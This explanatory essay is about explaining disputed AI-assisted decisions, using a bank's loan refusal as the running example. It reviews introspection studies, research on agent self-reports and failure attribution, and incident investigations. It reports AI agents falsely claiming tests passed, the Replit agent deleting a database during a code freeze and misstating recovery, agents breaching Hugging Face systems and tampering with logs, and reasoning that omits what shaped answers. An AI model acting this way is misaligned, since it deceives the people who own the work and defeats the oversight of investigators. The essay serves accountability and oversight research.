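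In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

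People can even reverse cause and effect when explaining their own judgments. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these traits had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the traits.

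Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by retrieving the cause from memory. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. The best support for this comes from an experiment with an excerpt from a novel. A passage about a baby's messy crib made no measurable difference to the excerpt's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the excerpt without the passage predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' accounts were no better than other people's guesses. Almost anyone asked why a bank refused a loan would likewise guess low savings.

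Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who gave a different reason could have named a more important one.

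*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that the usual sceptical reading of the stocking experiment confuses the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Even if that is right, it doesn't help the bank much, because the applicant is asking about causes.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* provides more encouraging evidence. It compared the weights people said they gave to each attribute of their options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

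These results are compatible with the older ones. The participants were reporting on attributes they were there to compare, while the shoppers missed an influence they didn't regard as a reason. An officer may therefore know fairly well how much savings usually count in their decisions, but still give an unreliable account of how a red "refuse" on the screen affected them.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

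The stocking experiment compares groups, so it can't identify a particular shopper who gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

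Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of the 354 swapped rounds, or 13%. They detected at most 26% of the swaps when their later remarks are also counted. In most of the other rounds, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Raters who didn't know which rounds involved a swap found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those from rounds without one. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so they couldn't have been about the original choice. Others fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

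Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran the task on a computer with 41 people and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 rounds. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When later asked to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they identified 83% of those they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils widened at the swapped pictures even in rounds where they said nothing, which suggests surprise. About 80% of participants seem to have noticed at least one swap without reporting it. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swap was part of the experiment.

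That experiment used colour photographs of varied scenes. A second one used black-and-white faces like those in the 2005 study, and its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Memory for unfamiliar faces is poor, so this doesn't prove that they had missed the rest. Some of the 2005 participants probably did miss the swap, but fewer than the original figures suggest.

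The criticism suggests that people are more observant, but not that their stated reasons are more reliable. Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and eight of those ten said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. So people sometimes explain a choice they know, or at least suspect, they didn't make. A loan officer has stronger motives to do the same, because the form has a box for the reason, a manager may read it, and questioning the system takes time.

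### The officer's note

The officer may have refused because the model advised it, then typed a reason that any colleague would accept. The officer may also have copied the reason from the screen. If the screen gave low savings as the main factor behind the score, the note would then repeat the model's explanation, and a letter that cited both would make one piece of evidence look like two.

Research on AI advice supports both worries. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people found advice on moral dilemmas more plausible when it came with an argument, but were no more influenced by it. The paper suggests that people accept the advice first and justify accepting it afterwards. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers who made their own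 judgement first were less likely to reproduce bad AI advice, both in their teaching plans and in the rationale they gave for them. Bad advice can therefore end up in the written reasons as well as in the decision.

Asking officers how much the model influenced them won't settle the matter either. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the measured influence was equally large.

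The bank can test how closely its officers' notes follow the screen by giving them old files and choosing at random whether the screen shows savings or income as the main factor. Either display is truthful as long as it names the reference group, because which factor has the largest attribution depends on that group.

Suppose officers write "insufficient savings" on 80% of the files when the screen names savings, and on 20% when it names income. By the same reasoning as for the effect of advice, officers would have written a different reason on at least (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75% of the first group's "insufficient savings" files if the screen had named income. The savings notes in that group would mostly be evidence of what the screen showed.

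### How much an AI agent's report leaves out

AI agents routinely describe their own work. When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes the developer a message about what it changed and whether the tests pass. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command.

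They compared three records from each session:

- the plan, meaning what the agent wrote about its next steps
- the log, which the surrounding software recorded
- the report, meaning the agent's final message

To compare prose with commands, they converted all three into sequences built from six action types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising tasks, and other. A language model extracted planned steps and claims from the agents' prose. The researchers checked by hand the planned steps it had extracted from 50 passages, and about 81% were in the text.

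On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This low figure is partly due to the method, which matches each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims, so a typical report couldn't score above 7%, even if one of its claims accurately covered 20 edits.

A second measure has a similar limit. A language model that saw only the report tried to list the types of action in the log. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong items. But a list of six actions from a log of 59, all correct, would score only 0.18. Both results show that reports are very incomplete, but not that what they do contain is false.

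More important for a bank, the reports were about equally incomplete whether the work was good or bad. They left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when developers later changed or removed the agent's code. An incomplete report is therefore only weak evidence that something went wrong.

### Drift towards the plan

The study also tested whether an agent's report describes what it planned to do instead of what it did. For example, a loan agent might plan to read the application, run a credit check and write a recommendation. If it then skips the credit check and reads a second document instead, it might still report that it ran the check.

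| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, execute, write |
| Log | read, read, write |
| Report | read, execute, write |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculate two numbers from such sequences:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order. The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The report matches the plan completely and the log by two-thirds, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive repair value means the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

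Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair value was zero, so reports didn't generally match the plan better than the log. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports fitted the log better when agents kept to their plans, and tended to resemble the plan when agents had largely abandoned it.

Part of that rise follows from the formulas alone. If the log contains every planned step in order, then any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. The highest possible repair goes up as more planned steps go missing from the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the records, which doesn't remove this effect. A comparison with reports taken from unrelated sessions would have shown how much of the correlation isn't produced by the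 formulas.

Arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain why the report matches the plan better than the log, though. A typical log is about ten times as long as a typical plan, so it has many more chances to match the report. When the plan still matches better, the report probably includes a step that the agent never took, or took in a different order. If a bank's agent produces a plan and a report that agree, the bank therefore shouldn't treat this as confirmation that the report is accurate until it has looked at the log.

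### The check that failed

The study couldn't establish what share of the agents' claims were false. Simple matching rules couldn't classify some of the claims, so a language model was used to judge whether the log supported them. The researchers checked 99 of these by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, and found support for 36%, compared with the model's 67%. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected, and rejected 7 that they accepted.

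The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.185, where 1 would be perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. They chose the 99 hand-checked claims to cover each kind of verdict, so the hand-checked figure isn't an overall rate either. A bank that wants one language model to check another's account should test the checker by hand in the same way.

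One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the text of some test files but run no tests. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected existing work. In most of the unsupported claims in the hand-checked sample, the agent similarly claimed a result without taking the action that would have produced it. The exact figures may not apply to a loan agent, since all the sessions involved coding and 83% came from a single tool.

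### Explanations after the answer is known

After a complaint, a bank might tell its AI system that a refusal was wrong and ask what happened. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models in a similar way. Each model had to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers: a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy had written the most formal answer, which led many models to attribute it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led to its choices.

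The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the model had no information about where the texts came from. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The last column counts explanations that included a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping".

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
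| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 produced by far the most self-critical explanations, and 108 of its 114 began by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate model and the most confident. The self-criticism seems to depend more on the model's style than on its accuracy, since Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were nearly as inaccurate but rarely mentioned stereotyping.

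This was a small test that used three texts, and its word count can't separate self-blame from other uses of the word. The self-criticism may even have been correct, since Lee also thinks the models mistook formal writing for a sign of age. The result is a reason not to trust a model more when it explains its errors well, but it doesn't prove the explanations false. Stated confidence was also a poor guide, since three of the models (GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) tended to report slightly higher confidence when they were wrong.

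The way the bank asks can also affect the reply. Asking "You wrongly refused this applicant. Why?" tells the model what to conclude and invites an apology. The bank will learn more if it first asks which documents and figures the recommendation relied on, without revealing that anyone has complained.

### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the output?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text comes before any complaint about the answer, it looks like better evidence than a later explanation. Researchers can test the reasoning by adding a detail to the question that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

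In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The design resembles that of the stocking experiment, and the result is similar, though somewhat better. Both models date from early 2025, so current models' rates may be quite different.

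Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it, as *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues. If a loan agent adds up six months of payments in its written reasoning, it probably used those sums. If it writes only that the savings "seem low", it may have been going to refuse the loan anyway.

Unlike the officer, the agent can run again on the same file. Suppose the file contained a branch employee's comment, "looks weak to me". The bank could run the agent 100 times with the comment and 100 times without it. If the agent recommends refusal in 70 runs with the comment and 40 without, but its reasoning never mentions the comment, the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the recommendation.

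### Training models to report on themselves

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as loans or flats, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights. Even so, the models could report the weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the models weren't just guessing plausible reasons, which is what Nisbett and Wilson's participants seemed to do. Further training on correct reports made the models' reports more accurate, including about other decisions.

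This resembles the encouraging result for people and has the same limit. A model's report of how much savings count across many applications doesn't explain why it recommended refusing this one.

Joglekar and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tried another method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The model first answers as usual, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so an admission doesn't lower the reward for the first answer. The model often admitted failures that its first answer had concealed, and training improved this modestly. But someone or something has to judge whether the report is honest, and a judge as lenient as the one in the coding study would reward many false claims of success.

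### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Fortune reported that month that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway.

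The agent admitted the deletion, and that partial truth may have made the rest of its account easier to believe. A user who believed the false part could have given up on recoverable data. The agent also said it had "panicked", as a person might well say after such a mistake. A log can confirm that a system ran a deletion command, but not that it panicked. An answer to the database's owner should include the command and the time it ran, but not list panic as a cause.

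### Using self-reports in the answer

Self-reports still contain information that logs don't. A record of clicks can't show that the officer was looking for signs of fraud, had misread the savings figure, or believed that the bank had raised its threshold. The officer may also be the only person who can tell the bank about a call to the applicant from a private phone. Each of these is a lead that the bank can check. An agent's plan can also provide leads, because a missing credit check is much easier to notice if the agent wrote beforehand that it would run one.

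An officer's admission that they didn't open the savings statement deserves more weight than some other self-reports, because the officer risks discipline by making it and so has little reason to make it up. The same inference doesn't work for an AI system that criticizes itself as a matter of style.

The answer should include who gave each self-report and when, and compare the report with the log. Suppose that in the loan case the screen listed savings as the main factor, and the officer never opened the savings statement, but an AI agent had opened it earlier.

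| Self-report | When | What the log shows | What the bank can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's note: "insufficient savings" | At confirmation | The screen already displayed savings as the main factor | "The officer gave insufficient savings as the reason. The model's explanation on the officer's screen gave the same reason." |
| Officer: "I checked the savings statement" | Four months later, after the complaint | The officer didn't open it | "The officer remembers checking the savings statement, but our log has no record of the officer opening it." |
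| Agent: "Savings verified" | At the end of its run | The agent opened the statement | "The AI agent opened your savings statement before it recommended refusal." |

When a self-report conflicts with the log, the log may be incomplete. The officer may have read a paper copy of the statement or looked at it on a colleague's screen. The bank should ask the officer about the difference before it sends the letter, and keep both the original self-report and the reply.

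## How well do investigations after a failure find its cause?

Even with logs and self-reports, someone has to work out what went wrong. Researchers have measured how well automated investigators do this for teams of AI agents, in which several language models with different roles pass work to each other. People mark the cause of each failure, and the researchers count how often the automated investigator gives the same answer. Nobody can score the investigation of a real accident this way, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Readers have to judge it by its evidence and by who carried it out.

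### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of logs from 184 failed attempts to answer research questions. The logs come from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these, each for a single question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, such as an agent that browses the web. Magentic-One produced 58 of the logs, some more than 90 steps long.

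Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each. A mistake is decisive if the team would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and everything afterwards gone right. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. They discussed those until all three agreed, then checked each other's work. The whole process took about 84 hours.

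The team then gave the same job to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model chooses the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that again until one step is left.

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent responsible, with 53.5% correct on average, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

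They did better at finding overall patterns. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. A developer could use that to decide what to repair first, but it wouldn't explain why a particular run failed.

### From logs to causal graphs

Later methods try to reconstruct how an error travelled. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, use a language model to turn the log into a graph before looking for the cause. Their method, CHIEF, works in four stages:

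1. It divides the run into subtasks and extracts what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
2. It links the subtasks, agents and steps that relied on one another.
3. It writes down what a correct result for each subtask would have looked like, then works backwards from the failure to find where the run fell short.
4. It checks whether each suspected error began at that step or came from an earlier one, and discards errors that the agents later corrected.

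Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, also trace dependencies between steps, and they reran the three original methods with newer models.

| Method, tested on Who&When | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 results, with GPT-4o | 54% | 14% |
| Best of the same methods with 2026 models | 64% | 38% |
| CHIEF, both groups of systems combined | 77% | 45% |
| DeFA, with its best model | 72% | 53% |

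Newer models account for much of the improvement in finding the step. The rows aren't strictly comparable, though. CHIEF's figures come from runs in which it was given the right answer to the research question, while the 2025 figures average runs with and without that answer. CHIEF can also look up worked solutions to other questions from the two collections that the test questions came from. An investigator facing a new kind of failure wouldn't have such solutions.

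The links in CHIEF's graph are a language model's interpretation of the text. CHIEF doesn't rerun anything, so its claim that a different action would have prevented the failure is also a judgement. FAMAS, an older method, repeats the failed task many times and compares the runs. It found the decisive step in 41% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 29% for CHIEF, but processed about eight times as much text. On the other logs, which were shorter, FAMAS did much worse than CHIEF.

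Investigators also do better with fuller records. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that these gaps make at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and system details. Their main method found the decisive step in 30% of these, but in 17% when they withheld the inputs and system details. Letting the investigator rerun the system raised the figure to 33%.

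### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid relying on people's judgement by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger dataset built this way, Who&When Pro. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if the error made it fail, so they know one cause of each failure for certain.

These failures are also much easier to explain. Deng and colleagues found that, with the same model, the all-at-once method located the decisive step in 18% of the original Who&When logs but 70% of a sample from Who&When Pro. This may be partly because inserted errors leave traces that real mistakes don't.

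Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether planted errors leave such traces by using a simple classifier that reads each step without comparing it to the others. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, the classifier found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped after the planted error, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one in 99.7% of runs. Models trained on the known answers scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

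On another dataset, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because the dataset mixed planted and natural errors. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. A bank that buys an investigation tool should therefore ask for its results on natural errors.

### Is there always one decisive step?

A score against an answer key also means little if experts would disagree about the key. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, and 56% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how the agents should have worked. For example, an expert who thinks an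 agent should search the web first will object to a step that another expert considers a reasonable start.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated language models by accepting only one right answer. Their conclusion is partly convincing, but a step that only one expert marked may also be that expert's mistake. People agree more when they have to choose a single step. Chen and colleagues report agreement of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For coding agents, *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78 on a similar scale. Its annotators also replaced the step they chose with a corrected one and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the step was probably one cause of the failure, though perhaps not the only one.

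The definition of a "decisive" mistake can matter even more than the choice of expert. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, while Chen and colleagues pick the point at which failure became inevitable. If a person or agent was responsible for catching an earlier error and missed it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the step where they missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then.

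Suppose that the loan applicant has savings of 40, an AI agent reads the figure as 4, and the officer, whose job includes checking it, confirms the refusal. The cause is the agent's misreading under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but the officer's confirmation under Chen and colleagues' definition. Two investigators, each using one of these definitions, could agree on every event and still give the applicant opposite answers about whether the machine or the human was responsible. This will happen often in human-supervised systems because the overseer's job is to catch the model's errors.

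Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to re-examine 88 of the Who&When logs and find where each error began. The result matched the step chosen by the original experts in 40 logs, was earlier in 37 and was later in 11. When it was earlier, the plan usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agents only acted on it at the experts' "decisive" step. When it was later, the agents had mostly repaired the mistake that the experts had marked, and something else caused the failure. The researchers checked the 11 later cases by hand, but a wider human check is still to come, so the exact split is uncertain.

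They also found a cause that Who&When's labels could not record. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One logs, the model supplier's content filter blocked the orchestrator's request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Each label had to name an agent, and in 21 of the 25 logs that agent is not the orchestrator. A reader who sees only the label would not learn that the run crashed, though the named agent may well have made a serious mistake earlier, and the run might have failed anyway. This finding came from a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

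### Four investigations compared

Investigators of a real accident can look beyond the agents in the log. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The other cases are from 2026, when AI agents under test reached real systems outside their tests. In July, agents at OpenAI compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported on this in August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as did METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own models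 reached real systems during testing. Both companies cited misconfigured tests.

| Investigation | Main evidence | Cause named | Who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB on Tempe | Vehicle data, video of the operator, phone records, company procedures, interviews | The operator's inattention, with the company's safety practices contributing | An independent federal agency |
| OpenAI on its agents | Its own records, with outside security advisers | Models acting against their tasks, and weak security | The company that ran the tests |
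| METR on OpenAI's agents | Six days of access at OpenAI | What the agents were trying to achieve | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group |
| Anthropic and Meta | Their own reviews | Misconfigured tests | The companies that ran the tests |

### Operator, software and company in Tempe

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms.

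The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, and the 2019 paper on causal models by Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues repeats her account. But the NTSB concluded from video and phone records that she had been looking at her own phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Without those records, her account might have remained the accepted explanation.

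The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It then lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. It attributes all three to a weak safety culture. It also includes the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's classification errors appear in the findings but not in this statement.

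The but-for test gives no obvious reason for that order, because either an attentive operator or software that recognised the pedestrian in time would probably have prevented the crash. Putting one of them first is a judgement about the operator's job, much like Chen and colleagues' rule. Someone who read only the first line would think a phone caused the accident. The company's part is visible only because the investigators asked why one person was supposed to watch an automated car for hours, and what the company had done to keep that person alert.

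### Why "misconfiguration" and "the model did it" can both be true

OpenAI attributed the July incident to both the models' behavior and the safeguards around them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company states that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment, meaning what the models try to do, as of security. The technical report lists remedies for both, including changes to training, network protections and monitoring.

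If an incident requires both a gap in the test's isolation and a model that uses the gap, removing either would have prevented the incident, so each is a but-for cause. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and dividing the cause into, say, 60% set-up and 40% model would have no clear meaning.

Which cause belongs in the answer depends on the foil, the case the asker is comparing the event with. The answer should describe the set-up if the question is why this happened in this test when the same model had caused no trouble in others, and the model if the question is why this model did it when another in the same test did not. An investigator can check both explanations by running the same model in a properly isolated test, and other models in a copy of the original test that has the same faults but cannot reach real systems.

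"Misconfigured" can also describe two different situations. In one, the test's instructions wrongly identify a real system as the agent's practice target. The agent then does harm by following its instructions, and the fault lies mostly with whoever set up the test. In the other, the instructions are correct but the test fails to enforce them. An agent that goes outside the test has then done something its task didn't call for, and fixing the enforcement doesn't remove that tendency. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a disclosure that reports the misconfiguration but leaves out the agent's instructions.

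The same applies at the bank. Suppose wrong permissions let its AI agent open the files of an applicant's relatives, and the agent uses what it finds to recommend refusing the application. The bank can truthfully say that its permissions were wrong, but the applicant will still want to know why the agent opened those files and whether it would do so again wherever it had access.

The technical report also includes the counterfactual claim that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the human decision to run these tests without those safeguards was an important cause. Because the claim is reassuring for a company that sells those products, it would be more convincing if an outsider had tested it.

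### What an outside investigator adds

A deployer that investigates itself has an interest in the result. Blaming the set-up lets it promise a quick repair and keep selling the model, while blaming the model may spare the staff who designed the test from criticism. OpenAI deserves some credit for blaming both. Axios quotes its admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and OpenAI had little reason to invent a statement that reflects badly on it.

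Outside investigators can still change the explanation of a failure. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for the answers to a test. According to a summary by the technology company noze, METR's reconstruction indicated that they were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored the test worked. The difference matters because hiding the answers more carefully would not address attempts to understand the scoring program.

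METR's conclusion about motive is also an inference, because agents' messages and written reasoning are self-reports. Some of these agents also interfered with the record. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that they tried to tamper with logs, and the noze summary reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An investigator who trusted every transcript could therefore have been wrong about both what the agents did and why.

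OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, while the version of the report on Redwood Research's website gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the origin of the behaviour, which OpenAI traced to May, according to CyberScoop. The outside report can therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July, but the explanation of how they came to behave that way rests mainly on the company's own work. The investigators marked some redactions in the text and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

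The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data. Logs show the order of events, but investigators need this access to separate the model's contribution from the set-up's, by changing one and keeping the other the same.

The NTSB was in a stronger position than METR because it could require companies to hand over evidence, chose its own questions, and took 20 months instead of six days. It still needed Uber's engineers to explain the car's data, because outsiders rarely understand a system as well as the people who built it. The NTSB usually handles this by letting a company supply and check facts but not take part in the analysis or decide on the cause.

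A bank that asks an auditor to investigate disputed refusals can follow the same rule by letting the auditor choose the files and dates. If the bank picks one week in June, the auditor may confirm that officers read every file that week but never learn that the bank raised its threshold in May.

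## How does the answer change what people understand, contest and blame?

Even an accurate letter can leave the applicant worse off if they misunderstand it, accept a wrong decision because the letter sounds competent, or blame an officer who had little control over the result. Most experiments on understanding, checking and blame used invented cases in which the participants had nothing at stake, and some had fewer than 20 participants.

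### Understanding more and feeling surer

In an experiment that Lim, Dey and Avrahami published in 2009, more than 200 people saw examples of a system's behavior with different kinds of explanation, then took a test on how it worked. People who read why the system had done something understood it better than people who read why it had not done something else. Today's systems are very different, so the result may not carry over. But the experiment tested what people had learned, while some later ones only ask participants how well they think they understand.

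*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports an experiment that used responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group read a full explanation of what the system did. Another read a shorter, contrastive explanation of only why the system chose that action over an alternative. The third group got no explanation.

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations (medians of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5) than with full ones (3.0 and 3.17). They felt they understood the system better with contrastive explanations in only one of the six situations. Across six comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that contrastive explanations improve even the feeling of understanding.

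In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation. The paper treats higher trust as a good result because the systems were trustworthy. A bank can't assume that a refusal was correct when the applicant disputes it. If the refusal was wrong, an explanation that increases trust makes the applicant less likely to challenge the decision.

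A badly chosen foil also seems to have made a contrastive explanation less appealing. In one situation, the explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, because that was true either way. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake.

The paper also describes an earlier study by Omeiza and others on self-driving cars. People who read contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who read ordinary "why" answers, but they were better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. A short contrastive explanation may therefore help an applicant see whose action mattered without teaching them much about the model.

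### Checking what an agent did

Helping someone discover that a system got something wrong is harder. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested *HANSEL*, a tool for checking AI agents that search the web. In the logs they analysed, agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed only about three of those steps to verify the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that mattered, reopens them with the agent's search settings in place, and highlights the relevant parts in red.

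In the experiment, 14 people each checked an agent's answers to eight tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Half of the answers were wrong. In the Detroit task, for example, the agent had searched in Highland Park. Each person used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary display, which showed the answer and links to its sources, for the other four. Both displays included the full log.

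| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the person got the answer right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Correct answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |

HANSEL clearly saved time and raised confidence, but the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL highlighting the relevant evidence, and in 17 of 28 without it. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether it had carried them out properly. All participants knew that their job was to check and that a researcher was watching, so people may well check less carefully in everyday use.

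*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem in a study of 12 people. A new display helped them find errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study is too small to measure either effect precisely, but the added confidence is worrying because people who feel sure have little reason to check again.

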